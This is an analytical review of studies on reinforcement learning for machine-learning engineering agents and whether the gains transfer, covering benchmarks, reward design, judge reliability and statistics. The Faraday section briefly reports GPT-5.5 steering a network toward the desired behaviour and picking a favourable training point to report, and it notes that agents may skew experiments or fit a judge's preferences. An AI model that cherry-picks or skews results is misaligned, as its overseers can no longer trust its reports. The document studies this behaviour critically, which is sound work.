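Training with AceGRPO raised the model's medal rate from 27.3% to 51.5% on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, with 12 hours for each competition and three runs. Ordinary GRPO reached only 34.9% with the same number of training steps, and a model that imitated successful attempts from the AceGRPO training reached 36.4%. The training method can therefore matter as much as the decision to train on these tasks.

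*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a collection of 5,758 tasks, which its developers built from Kaggle competitions, Kaggle datasets and existing benchmarks. They excluded competitions that overlap with MLE-bench. Training raised the medal rate of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on MLE-bench Lite from 39.4% to 60.6% in the same harness. The developers also trained the Qwen3 model that Cai and colleagues had used, and its rate rose from 34.9% to 53.0%. Both groups brought that model to just over 50%, although the Frontis-MA1 collection was 43 times as large. The harnesses differed, so the comparison is rough, but the number of tasks doesn't seem to be decisive.

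*Frontis-MA1* also reports results on NatureBench Lite, which goes beyond competition-style engineering. The trained model matched the state of the art on 70% of the tasks, compared with 50% for the untrained model in the same harness. This is encouraging evidence of wider transfer, but the harness produced a larger gain than the training did, raising the untrained model's score from 20% to 50%.

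Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that trained the 12 specialists, tested on more competitions than any study above. They trained two Qwen3.5 models on 45 MLE-Dojo competitions and tested them on 14 others, plus 60 Kaggle tasks from the DSBench benchmark. Each model attempted each task eight times. In every category, the held-out MLE-Dojo competitions had larger datasets than any of the training competitions.

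World Model RL was designed mainly to reduce the compute needed for training. A language model reads the agent's program and predicts its score. The system runs the programs for only about a tenth of the groups, to correct the predictions. This cut training for the larger, 9-billion-parameter model from 1,174 GPU-hours to 349.

The performance measure was the share of human entrants that an entry beats. On the 14 held-out competitions, the 9-billion-parameter model rose from 9.6% to 18.8% with ordinary GRPO and to 21.6% with the new method. On DSBench, it rose from 23.9% to 31.2% with GRPO and to 32.8% with the new method. The smaller model also improved on both tests. These are probably the most persuasive results on old competitions, because they cover 74 tasks and include an untrained control. The transfer was uneven, however. With the new method, the larger model went from 17.4% to 38.0%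 on tabular data, but only from 3.4% to 7.4% on images.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues give a good reason for not counting medals. Models of this size win medals in only one or two competitions, always the same ones, so the count can stay flat while the model improves on the other competitions.

### 848 synthetic tasks from 60 competitions

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates new competitions instead of collecting more. Its system, SandMLE, starts from 60 MLE-bench competitions outside the Lite set and aims to make whole attempts quick enough for GRPO. Programs for the original competitions took 196 seconds to run on average, mostly because the datasets were large. Each synthetic task has only 50 to 200 examples, which cut the average to 14 seconds.

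A language model builds each task in four steps. As a "data strategist", it reduces a competition to its abstract structure, moves that structure to another industry, adds a difficulty such as noise or blur, and invents a hidden rule that connects the data to the answers. As a developer, it writes a program that generates the data and runs simple methods on it. The scores of these methods set the medal thresholds. It then writes the grader and finally the task description.

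In one of the original competitions, entrants identify animals in photographs. SandMLE turned it into a task of classifying road damage seen from a moving vehicle, using 147 artificial images. The images get blurrier from one frame to the next, and minor damage in blurred images counts as intact road. A gold medal requires a score of 0.68, and silver requires 0.55.

The system began with 1,200 task designs and discarded those whose programs failed or whose medal thresholds were in the wrong order. Of the 912 that remained, 848 went into training and 64 into validation.

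The reward has a maximum of 1 and adds up credit for a series of milestones:

reward = 0.1 × share of steps in the right format + 0.3 if the entry is valid + 0.1 if it beats the median + 0.2 if it reaches bronze + 0.2 if it reaches silver + 0.1 if it reaches gold

With perfect formatting, the milestone reward is 0.4 for a valid entry below the median, 0.5 for one just above it, and 0.7, 0.9 or 1.0 for a bronze, silver or gold medal. The largest increase is the 0.3 for submitting a valid file. Zhou and colleagues also tried a reward given only for formatting and gold medals. With that reward, the 30-billion-parameter model won medals in 13.6% of the Lite competitions, half its rate with the milestone reward.

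They trained three Qwen3 models in ReAct, a simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. They then tested all three on MLE-bench Lite in ReAct, and the two larger ones also in AIDE and AIRA, which organise the search for better solutions in more elaborate ways. The table shows the results before and after training, converted from percentages to numbers of competitions out of 22.

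| Model | Harness | Medals | Valid entries | Entries above the human median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | ReAct | 3 → 5 | 15 → 14 | 4 → 6 |
| 14B | ReAct | 4 → 5 | 16 → 17 | 4 → 6 |
| 14B | AIDE | 6 → 7 | 22 → 22 | 8 → 9 |
| 14B | AIRA | 2 → 5 | 22 → 22 | 5 → 8 |
| 30B | ReAct | 3 → 6 | 15 → 22 | 4 → 8 |
| 30B | AIDE | 3 → 3 | 21 → 22 | 4 → 4 |
| 30B | AIRA | 4 → 6 | 19 → 22 | 6 → 9 |

(For the untrained 14B model in ReAct, the published figures list six medals by colour but a total of four. Only four of its entries beat the median, so four is probably right.)

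The 30B model doubled its medal rate in the harness it had trained in, from 13.6% to 27.3%, but did not improve in AIDE. A difference in tools may have contributed. The ReAct prompt offers the agent a tool that grades its submission, with instructions to keep refining the code until the score is good enough, whereas MLE-bench normally lets agents check only the file's format. If the tool also worked during the final test, the model may have partly learned how to use it, which would not help in a harness without one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because both of the larger models improved in AIRA.

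Zhou and colleagues also compared RL with imitation by training the same models on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at the 60 original competitions. In ReAct, the imitation-trained 30B model won five medals on the Lite set, nearly as many as with SandMLE. But on 62 other tasks from MLE-Dojo, run in that benchmark's own harness, imitation lowered the model's share of valid entries from 71.0% to 17.7%, while SandMLE raised it to 83.9%. Imitation seems to have made the model much more dependent on one way of working than RL did.

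### Better predictors or more valid files?

An entry must be valid to win a medal, so the medal rate is the product of two numbers:

medal rate = share of entries that are valid × share of valid entries that win medals

After training, the 30B model in ReAct submitted valid files in all 22 competitions, up from 15, and its medal rate among valid submissions rose from 20% (3 in 15) to 27% (6 in 22). If the medal rate had stayed at 20%, the model would have won about 4.4 medals, so on this rough calculation about half of the three extra medals came from submitting more valid files. The share is smaller if the competitions where the untrained model failed to produce a valid file were also harder to win.

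The results on MLE-Dojo are less favourable. The last column shows the average score for valid entries, calculated by dividing the benchmark's leaderboard score (here out of 100) by the share of entries that are valid. This assumes that invalid entries count as zero in the leaderboard score.

| Model | Harness | Valid entries | Score | Score per valid entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | MLE-Dojo's own | 27.4% → 40.3% | 9.6 → 12.6 | 35 → 31 |
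| 14B | AIDE | 74.2% → 75.8% | 37.7 → 37.9 | 51 → 50 |
| 30B | MLE-Dojo's own | 71.0% → 83.9% | 29.1 → 38.6 | 41 → 46 |
| 30B | AIDE | 59.7% → 77.4% | 26.0 → 28.7 | 44 → 37 |

The overall score rose in all four comparisons, but the average score of valid entries rose in only one. Most of the measurable gain here came from producing valid entries more often. The models did not necessarily get worse at building predictors, since the newly valid entries may come from harder tasks and lower the average.

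Cai and colleagues provide stronger evidence that training helps a model build better predictors. Across three runs of 22 competitions, their model's valid entries rose from 56 to 66 after training, and its medals rose from 18 to 34. The ten additional valid entries could account for at most ten of the 16 extra medals. The trained model also needed an average of only 3.7 steps to produce its first valid entry, down from 18.5, and those first entries won 18 medals, as many as the untrained model's final entries.

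Producing a valid file is a real part of engineering, since a program that crashes is useless to an employer. But it is also the part most likely to reflect familiarity with the contest routine, and a good harness can handle much of it without training. The strongest models have little left to gain here, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro already submitted a valid file every time in the tests by Cai and colleagues. Gains by small models that often fail to finish are therefore a poor guide to what the same training would do for a leading model.

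### How much can three extra medals prove?

SandMLE's headline result, the 30B model's rise from three medals to six in ReAct, could easily be luck. If the training made no difference and the nine medals landed at random among the 44 entries, 22 from each model, a split at least as uneven as six to three would happen about 46% of the time. That 46% is the p-value from Fisher's exact test, and researchers usually want a p-value below 5% before they rule out chance.

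Both models entered the same 22 competitions, but Fisher's test treats their entries as independent samples. Some of these competitions are easy enough for both models to win a medal and others are too hard for either, so neither kind helps to tell the models apart. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the competitions where exactly one model won a medal, and checks whether one model won more of them than chance would explain.

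The published totals don't show in which competitions only one of the two models won a medal. If the trained model kept the original three medals and added three, there are three such competitions, all in its favour, and the p-value is 0.25, the chance that three coin tosses all land the same way. If it lost the original three and won six others, the p-value is about 0.51. So a paired test wouldn't have found a statistically significant difference.

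The paired test would help if the gain were somewhat larger, though. If the trained model had kept its three medals and added six, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.09 and the paired test 0.03. A test that used each entry's leaderboard position could do better still, because it would also count improvements that fall short of a medal.

The other comparisons make pure luck less plausible. Across seven pairings of model and harness on MLE-bench Lite, SandMLE increased the medal count in six and left it unchanged in one, raising the total from 25 to 37. The pairings aren't independent, because they share competitions and training tasks, and Zhou and colleagues report no error bars. But three other groups, using repeated attempts, found larger gains on competitions their models hadn't practised. Some transfer to unseen Kaggle competitions therefore seems very likely, though its size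 and how much would carry over outside Kaggle are much less certain.

### Competitions that nobody has solved yet

In these Kaggle tests, an "unseen" competition is one that wasn't among the RL tasks. The model may still have been exposed to winning solutions online, a risk that Yang, Sarwar and colleagues acknowledge.

Comparing the model with a copy that had no RL training removes part of this problem. Both copies were pretrained on the same web pages, so memorization alone can't explain why one does better. But RL might teach a model to make better use of what it memorized, for example by trying the kind of solution that won a similar competition. That would raise its scores more on famous old competitions than on new ones, and comparing the two copies wouldn't reveal the difference.

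A decisive test would therefore use competitions that opened after the model's training data ended, or private datasets that have never been on the web. It would include an untrained control, as most of the comparisons above do, and also a control trained on unrelated tasks. It should use several harnesses, including at least one that is new to the model and one that makes producing a valid submission file almost automatic. Evaluators should publish the result for each competition so that others can run paired tests and distinguish gains in the rate of valid submissions from gains in their quality.

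It would also need many more than 22 competitions. With independent samples, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the medal rate from 13.6% to 27.3% would require roughly 130 competitions for each model. A paired design would need about 55 if the trained model won a medal in every competition where the original did, and nearly 100 if the original won a medal and the trained model did not in 5% of all competitions.

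The amount of computing would be manageable. If three models each attempted 100 competitions once in each of three harnesses, with 12 hours per attempt, the runs would take 10,800 machine-hours, or four and a half days on 100 machines. Finding 100 fresh competitions would be harder. An evaluator might have to commission private datasets, or use fewer competitions and compare leaderboard positions instead of medals.

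## Does training on paper replication and coding tasks carry over to other work?

Good results on unseen Kaggle competitions are weak evidence of how well a model will do other kinds of work. Two experiments from 2026 used tasks less like Kaggle competitions. The AI company Inherent trained a model to recreate missing figures from research papers. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, trained a model on programming tasks and tested it on six benchmarks built by other groups.

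### Remaking a missing figure

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) introduced Replica, a set of 310 tasks. They trained a model called Faraday on 242 tasks from machine learning papers. For testing, they kept the other 68, which come from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as materials science and weather forecasting.

To make a task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finds a figure that shows experimental results and permanently blanks it out. The agent receives the rest of the paper and the figure's caption. It has one hour to run the experiment and draw the figure, using a seventh of an H200 graphics processor. It can use the internet, but it isn't allowed to download the original paper or use existing code for it.

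Many of the original experiments took far more than an hour, so the agent often has to design a smaller one that still tests the paper's claim. This is probably the biggest difference from a Kaggle competition, because the agent has no metric for judging which simplifications are acceptable.

Grading is also harder. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, and Faraday never sees the rubric. The rubric covers how closely the new figure resembles the original, whether it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests that claim, how well the agent used its time and hardware, and whether it followed the rules. A GPT-5.5 judge then has ten minutes to inspect the agent's files, the record of its work and the original figure, and it can rerun the code. It scores each of the five qualities from 0 to 1, and the average is the reward.

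One rubric is for a 2002 paper on LSTMs, an older type of neural network. The missing figure shows how much training a network needs to time events correctly as the intervals between them get longer. To get full marks for the paper's claim, the agent must show that the improved LSTM needs much less training than the standard one at several intervals, or show the comparison and explain clearly why the result differed. An agent that uses an unrelated task scores zero for implementation. The rubric's writer couldn't see the figure and inferred from the rest of the paper that it should have two curves. An agent that drew only one curve would get about half marks for appearance, even if that inference was wrong.

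Faraday is a trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. It is instructed not to write code, so it plans the experiments and delegates the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which ran on GPT-5.5 for the final tests. Falck and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-5.5 has 5 trillion parameters, about 185 times as many as Faraday.

The researchers trained Faraday with a modified form of GRPO, using eight attempts at each task. In the later stages, the judge scored every attempt three times to reduce noise. It also estimated how much each step had contributed, because standard GRPO gives wasted hours as much credit as decisive ones. When they removed this step-by-step credit late in training, the average reward collapsed after about 50 updates.

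### Ahead of much larger models

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the held-out science tasks. If the three agents were equally good, each would come first about a third of the time. On the held-out tasks, Faraday's average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

The comparison also included the original Qwen model in Faraday's harness, with GPT-5.5 as its coding tool. This combination did worse than every other agent, including GPT-5.5 working alone. Before the training, the small model was apparently bad at directing a much stronger coding model, and the training made it useful in that role.

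Better instructions alone didn't produce the same gain. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote GPT-5.5's prompt after reading its earlier attempts and the judge's feedback, but the final prompt barely improved the score. The final prompt includes a complaint that agents often submit with more than 40 minutes left, so some of Faraday's advantage may come from persistence. That would fit its scores on the machine learning tasks, where it led mainly on experimental depth and on reproducing the claim, and only matched Claude on following the paper's method and on integrity.

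Falck and colleagues also read the attempts where Faraday's lead was largest. In another task from the LSTM paper, the network failed to learn at first, and the coding tool started to set its weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5 working alone steered the network towards the desired behaviour, then picked a favourable point in training to report. On a held-out materials science task, Faraday repeated each experiment five times and reported the spread, while GPT-5.5 ran each one once in its best attempt. Faraday showed good scientific habits in these attempts, but they were its largest wins and may not be typical.

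The results are limited as evidence about ML engineering because GPT-5.5 did the programming. The training taught Faraday the work around the code, such as choosing experiments, fitting them to the hardware and rejecting shortcuts. That work is a substantial part of an ML engineer's job, and the held-out tasks often involve training machine learning models too, but the results don't show that a 27-billion-parameter model can do the whole job. The same Qwen model, trained without the coding tool, earned lower rewards, and its training collapsed after about 300 steps.

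### How new were the new tasks?

The 73% figure was measured on "in-distribution" machine learning tasks that were also the training tasks, so it is not evidence of transfer. According to an appendix that breaks the same comparison down by rubric category, the sample was the 242 tasks in the training set. Training ran for 659 steps with ten tasks in each, so Faraday would have practised every task about 27 times, with eight attempts each time.

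The same problem affects the claim in Inherent's announcement, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), that Faraday struggles less with recent research and applies its skills to work the base model hadn't seen in pretraining. The comparison by publication year uses papers from the training set, so Faraday had practised replicating figures from 2026 papers that the base model may never have seen.

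The 60% result is much better evidence, because the held-out papers come from other fields and Faraday still led on them, though by less. Almost everything else stayed the same, including the blanked-out figure, the one-hour limit, the coding tool and the judge. Falck and colleagues conclude that Faraday learned a transferable approach to replication. That seems fair for figure replication under these rules, but they haven't tested Faraday on PaperBench, which they mention as a possible test for a more general agent trained on more tasks.

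Two smaller experiments changed more than the subject. In one, Faraday and Claude each made a single attempt at eight new replications, with up to eight hours and eight powerful GPUs. Faraday had the higher average score and won five of the eight. Three of the papers came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs, which helps rule out memorised results. But if the two agents were equally good, Faraday would still win at least five about 36% of the time. Falck and colleagues call for more tasks and a better check of the judge at this scale before anyone makes a stronger claim.

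In the other experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two variants of each of ten papers, one with a different dataset and one with a different claim. For example, the paper that introduced Adam, a popular training algorithm, shows that leaving out one correction step can make training unstable. One variant tests this on pictures of clothing instead of handwritten digits, and the other changes the claim to say that the step is unnecessary. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 variants.

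Scores on the reversed claims are hard to interpret. If the original finding is right, an honestly run experiment should usually contradict the altered paper. The published sample rubrics give credit for reporting a contradiction, but they also reward figures that support the altered claim. A high score could mean that the agent worked carefully or that it skewed the experiment to support that claim. Half of the altered papers also came from the training set, and Falck and colleagues caution that they never validated the judge on such tasks.

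### One grader for training and testing

Faraday's training reward and final test score came from the same kind of judge. Any grader's score partly reflects the grader's preferences, and training can improve a model's fit to those preferences as well as its skill.

Suppose 80% of a judge's score depends on the quality of the experiment and 20% on how well the agent presents it. If training improves quality by 5 points and presentation by 20, the score will rise by 8 points (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20), half of it from presentation. The score would rise just as much on new papers, because the judge would still reward the same things. The transfer ratio would be 1, even though the quality of the experiments had improved by only 5 points, not 8. Held-out tasks can show that a model hasn't memorised the answers, but they can't reveal this problem unless the grader changes too.

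GPT-5.5 was also both the judge and Faraday's coding tool. If it gave higher scores to code like its own, Faraday's lead over Claude could have been inflated. That wouldn't explain Faraday's slightly larger lead over GPT-5.5 working alone, so this is probably a minor concern. A bigger concern is that Faraday had thousands of practice attempts scored by the judge.

Falck and colleagues suggest that a judge who looks back over a whole attempt may be harder to game than a fixed check, because what it rewards can change. But they chose this judge partly for its consistency. Two independent runs of it agreed with a Kendall's tau of 0.66, meaning they put about 83% of pairs of attempts in the same order. That consistency makes the judge a good source of reward, but it also means that a model in training has a fairly stable set of preferences to learn.

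The judge's preferences match human ones only weakly. Nineteen researchers who had or were working towards PhDs ranked six attempts at each of ten tasks. Kendall's tau between the judge's rankings and theirs was 0.19, which means that they put about 60% of pairs in the same order. Tau between two humans was 0.30, or about 65% of pairs. A simpler judge, which used the same instructions for every task, had a tau of 0.15 with the humans.

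Agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks than these figures suggest, because Falck and colleagues deliberately picked tasks on which the two judges disagreed. The humans also disagreed with each other, which limits how well any judge could match them. But the study gives little support to the claim in the paper's heading that the judge "reliably captures human taste". When the two judges clearly disagreed about a pair, people sided with the rubric-based one 63% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than chance (p = 0.109).

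In a second study, eleven participants compared Faraday directly with its rivals. They produced 41 rankings without knowing which agent had made which attempt, and put Faraday first in 29 of them (71%). They ranked it above Claude in 80% of the rankings and above GPT-5.5 in 88%.

However, the researchers included only sets of attempts in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both Claude and GPT-5.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result shows that people often agree with the judge about Faraday's clearest wins, but Falck and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't show whether people prefer Faraday on average. Of the 29 tasks, 18 came from the training set.

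They also asked researchers who wrote four of the original papers for comments. The responses were mixed, including praise for a "nice and clever toy task design" and an objection that the chosen problem was "probably too easy". Both concern the kind of judgement a replication agent needs, but four papers are too few to show how often Faraday judges well.

A random sample of the held-out tasks would be much more informative. If three people each ranked one attempt from each agent on all 68 tasks, the 204 rankings would cost £30,600 before bonuses, at the £150 per ranking that Inherent paid. If the rankings were independent, there would be about an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference for Faraday over Claude. A second automatic judge, with a different underlying model and rubrics written by the papers' authors, would also help, as long as nobody used it in training.

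### Coding practice and six outside tests

The Surge AI experiment avoids much of this problem because its benchmarks have their own graders. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter open-weight model. Its developer describes it on the Kimi site as already optimised for long coding tasks. The experiment therefore tests what further training adds to a model that is already competent at coding.

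Experts wrote the 1,700 training tasks. In 1,000 of them, the model must make a specific change to a real code repository. In the other 700, it works on a command line to produce something, such as a file or a working service. Hidden checks determine whether the model's work meets the task's requirements. For the repository tasks, tests also check whether existing features still work.

The reward is simple:

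reward = share of the requested checks passed, or 0 if any existing feature breaks

An attempt that passes 3 of 12 checks on the requested work and breaks nothing earns 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and fails one of 100 tests of existing features earns 0. Partial credit keeps hard tasks useful for training because the reward could still show which attempt came closest when every attempt in a group fails. With groups of eight, that would happen about 66% of the time for a model that solved a task 5% of the time.

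The model went through the tasks only once, compared with Faraday's roughly 27 passes. Mehta and colleagues checked the training tasks against all six benchmarks and found no overlap. They then tested the model before and after training, with these results:

| Benchmark | Format compared with training | Harness | Task length | Released after data collection? | Tasks passed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
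| SWE-Bench Pro | Same: repository changes | Similar | Similar | No | 60.1% → 64.8% | 4.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same: command-line tasks | New | Similar | No | 67.4% → 82.0% | 14.6 |
| DeepSWE | Repository changes, but larger features | Similar | Longer | Yes | 31.0% → 43.4% | 12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder command-line tasks with open internet | Similar | Longer | Yes | 1.4% → 12.1% | 10.7 |
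| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | Similar | Up to 8 hours | Yes | 0.0% → 7.6% | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | New: complete software systems | New | Up to 10 hours | Yes | 5.0% → 25.0% | 20.0 |

The gains aren't smaller on benchmarks that differ more from the training tasks. SWE-Bench Pro improved least, though it should have improved most if the model had mainly learned the conventions of those tasks.

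The exact pattern may not mean much, however. The 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon is a rise from one task to five out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 42 points. SWE-Bench Pro may also have less room for improvement than its score suggests. *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, a blog post by the software company Faros AI, reports an OpenAI audit's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, most often because the hidden tests require more than the task description states. If no model could pass those tasks, the maximum score would be about 70%, and the training would have closed nearly half of the gap to that maximum.

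The evidence for an overall improvement is much stronger. Mehta and colleagues combined the five independent sets of tasks, counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 as one, and estimated an average gain of 7.0 points (confidence interval 3.0 to 11.0). If there were no real improvement, the chance of a difference this large would be below 0.1%. The corresponding chance for the three newer sets alone was 0.4%.

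These figures account for luck in which tasks the model passed, but not for variation between training runs. The researchers trained one model and tested it once on each benchmark. A second training run on the same tasks might have produced a noticeably better or worse model.

Two of the starting scores also came from other organisations. The original model scored 31.0% on the public DeepSWE leaderboard, but only 26.5% when Surge AI ran it in the same harness. That difference is almost as large as the whole gain on SWE-Bench Pro. Mehta and colleagues used the higher figure, which made their DeepSWE gain smaller. They never ran the original model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so some of the 14.6-point gain could come from differences in how the two organisations ran the test. Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the tiny SWE-Marathon are the only benchmarks with a new harness, so the evidence for transfer to new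 harnesses is weaker than the evidence for transfer to new tasks.

### Finishing the last few requirements

Mehta and colleagues also looked at why the original model failed on DeepSWE. The median of its 83 failed runs passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. One task listed 20 requirements for a web application. The original model built nearly all of it but put two functions in the wrong place, which caused 16 of the 137 tests to fail. The trained model put them where the specification required and passed every test.

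Such near-misses explain how a small improvement can raise a benchmark score a lot. If a task has 20 independent requirements and a model meets each one 97% of the time, it will pass the whole task about 54% of the time. If training raises its reliability on each requirement to 99%, it will pass about 82% of the time. The model could make that gain just by leaving fewer things unfinished, without learning any new programming techniques.

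The researchers found that the original model also often failed because it tested only the cases its code already handled, broke existing features, or checked its results against a mistaken assumption. The trained model avoided these errors on the same tasks. It also took fewer steps, with the median on DeepSWE falling from 150 to 98. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the training taught "a way of finishing work" more than new knowledge.

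That is a plausible explanation, but they concentrated on tasks that the original model failed and the trained one passed, where the trained model was bound to look better. With only one run per task, some of the differences must also be luck. Reading the cases where training turned a pass into a failure would show whether the new habits sometimes hurt performance.

It is also unclear how much the coding content mattered, because Mehta and colleagues had no control model trained with the same amount of RL on unrelated tasks. In earlier work they cite, their group trained a model on office tasks with no software engineering, and its SWE-Bench Pro score rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. That gain is at least as large as the one from 1,700 coding tasks, although the starting scores are too different for a close comparison. This makes it more plausible that the coding-trained model got better at finishing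 work in general, and harder to credit coding practice in particular.

The six benchmarks use different graders from the training but share a weakness with it, because they all score work that automatic checks can assess. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that RL with automatic scoring may make models better at tasks of this kind than at other work. Good documentation, for example, is hard to test automatically. A model that has learned to satisfy every hidden check may still write code that a colleague would struggle to maintain, and the results in the table would not show this.

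Very little of this evidence concerns ML engineering directly. Machine learning is one of seven domains in Terminal-Bench 3, and ML engineering is one of several kinds of project in SWE-Marathon. Mehta and colleagues don't report separate scores for either. A breakdown of the gains would involve very few tasks, since the trained model passed only five more tasks than the original on Terminal-Bench 4 and four more on SWE-Marathon.

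The habits they describe would still be useful to an ML engineer. But the training tasks came with precise lists of requirements, which many machine learning problems lack. A flawed training run may finish without an error and produce a slightly worse model, with no correct result to compare it against. The closest example in the study is a physics task with no reference solution. The original model simplified the problem from two dimensions to one and tested its program under the same mistaken assumption. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked backwards from it to get an independent check, and caught an instability before submitting. ML engineers often need to do this kind of checking, and testing it on machine learning problems would give much better evidence about transfer than another coding benchmark.

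## Do models learn to investigate, or to apply stock recipes?

An engineer with a new machine learning problem can study what makes it hard and design a method for it, or apply a stock recipe, a standard solution that works for most problems of that type. For data in tables, a common recipe is gradient-boosted trees with cross-validation. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Cross-validation estimates a model's accuracy by training it several times, each time holding back a different part of the data for testing. In a Kaggle-style environment, the reward depends only on the final score, so reinforcement learning could strengthen either habit.

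### How one recipe takes over

Suppose a model can approach a competition in three ways. In 40% of attempts it uses boosted trees, which earn a passing score 60% of the time. In another 40% it fine-tunes a neural network, which passes 50% of the time. In the remaining 20% it studies how the data were generated and builds a custom method, which is slower and more error-prone and passes only 30% of the time.

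In a very simple form of RL, the model trains to repeat its successful attempts. Each recipe's share then changes like this:

new share = old share × the recipe's success rate ÷ average success rate

The average success rate starts at 50%, so the first update raises the model's probability of choosing boosted trees from 40% to 48% (0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5) and lowers its probability of choosing the custom method from 20% to 12%. GRPO's updates differ in size, but they also make methods with above-average success rates more likely.

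Now suppose that a new problem defeats both standard recipes, while the custom method still works 30% of the time. The chance that one attempt succeeds, *p*, is the custom method's share times 0.3. The chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is called pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Updates | Boosted trees | Neural network | Custom method | Average success in training | pass@1 on the new problem | pass@10 | pass@100 |
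|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 6% | 46% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 48% | 40% | 12% | 52% | 3.6% | 31% | 97% |
| 2 | 55% | 38% | 7% | 54% | 2.1% | 19% | 88% |
| 5 | 71% | 28% | 1.1% | 57% | 0.3% | 3% | 28% |
| 10 | 86% | 14% | 0.04% | 59% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

A developer who watched only the average would see steady progress, even as the model went from almost certainly solving the new problem within 100 attempts to almost certainly failing to.

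The custom method becomes less common even though it often works. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a theoretical analysis of RL on language models, derives similar dynamics, in which training can make a correct strategy less likely if it is less general than the alternatives.

As the custom method gets rarer, training has fewer chances to reinforce it. After five updates, only about one in twelve groups of eight attempts would include it.

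The calculation assumes that the model picks recipes without considering the problem. A better model might recognise the unusual problem and switch to the custom method. Training would preserve that method if enough of the tasks required it.

A model can also lose some recipes when all of them are equally good. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) explains that giving every correct answer the same reward does nothing to preserve variety. A solution that is slightly more common early in training appears in more attempts, so it is reinforced more and becomes even more common.

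They tested this on five kinds of short problem with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph. After they trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RL methods, its correct answers were less varied than before in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, that number fell to 22.

The model could become more accurate without this narrowing. When d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model found and kept training on all of them equally, both accuracy and variety improved.

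### Sharpening what a model can already do

The best-known evidence that RL narrows models comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems before RL than after it.

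The gap also appeared during training. On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach a correct answer by guessing. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that the original model had solved. For 24 of them, at least one attempt reached the answer through valid reasoning. The researchers also made the trained model's output as random as the original's. It still did worse than the original at large *k*, so a loss of randomness doesn't explain the whole effect.

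Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, raised the student's success rate at every number of attempts, which suggests that the student had learned something new. This fits the experiment on nine Kaggle-style practice tasks, in which RL improved results on new competitions only after the model had imitated another model's runs.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers some support from a different area. Across 318 training runs aimed at improving a model's conduct, its developers could predict reward gains fairly well from the model's behaviour before RL (a correlation of 0.79). In their equation, reward grows in proportion to how much the attempts in a group differ and levels off at the pass@k ceiling.

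Several replies argue that RL can go further. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studies agents that must combine information from several uses of a tool. The original and RL-trained agents almost tied when given few attempts, but the trained agent's lead grew with more attempts, which is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, make a similar case using an artificial language, where they know exactly what the model saw in pretraining. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training tasks can also take a model beyond its starting ability.

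The result on tool use seems the most relevant to ML engineering, which also takes many steps. RL can't reinforce a success that never occurs, but a long task gives a model many chances to combine familiar steps in new ways. Yue and colleagues suggested that the lack of multi-step interaction might explain their findings.

Even where their findings hold, a higher pass@1 is valuable, because 256 attempts at one MLE-bench competition, at 24 hours each, would take a single machine more than eight months. The loss of variety matters more within an attempt, because many harnesses have the agent draft several solutions and develop the best.

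### What agents try first

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (2025), Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, mostly at Meta, examined those early drafts in 11,000 runs on MLE-bench. They recorded which type of model each agent planned to train in its first ideas, up to five per run.

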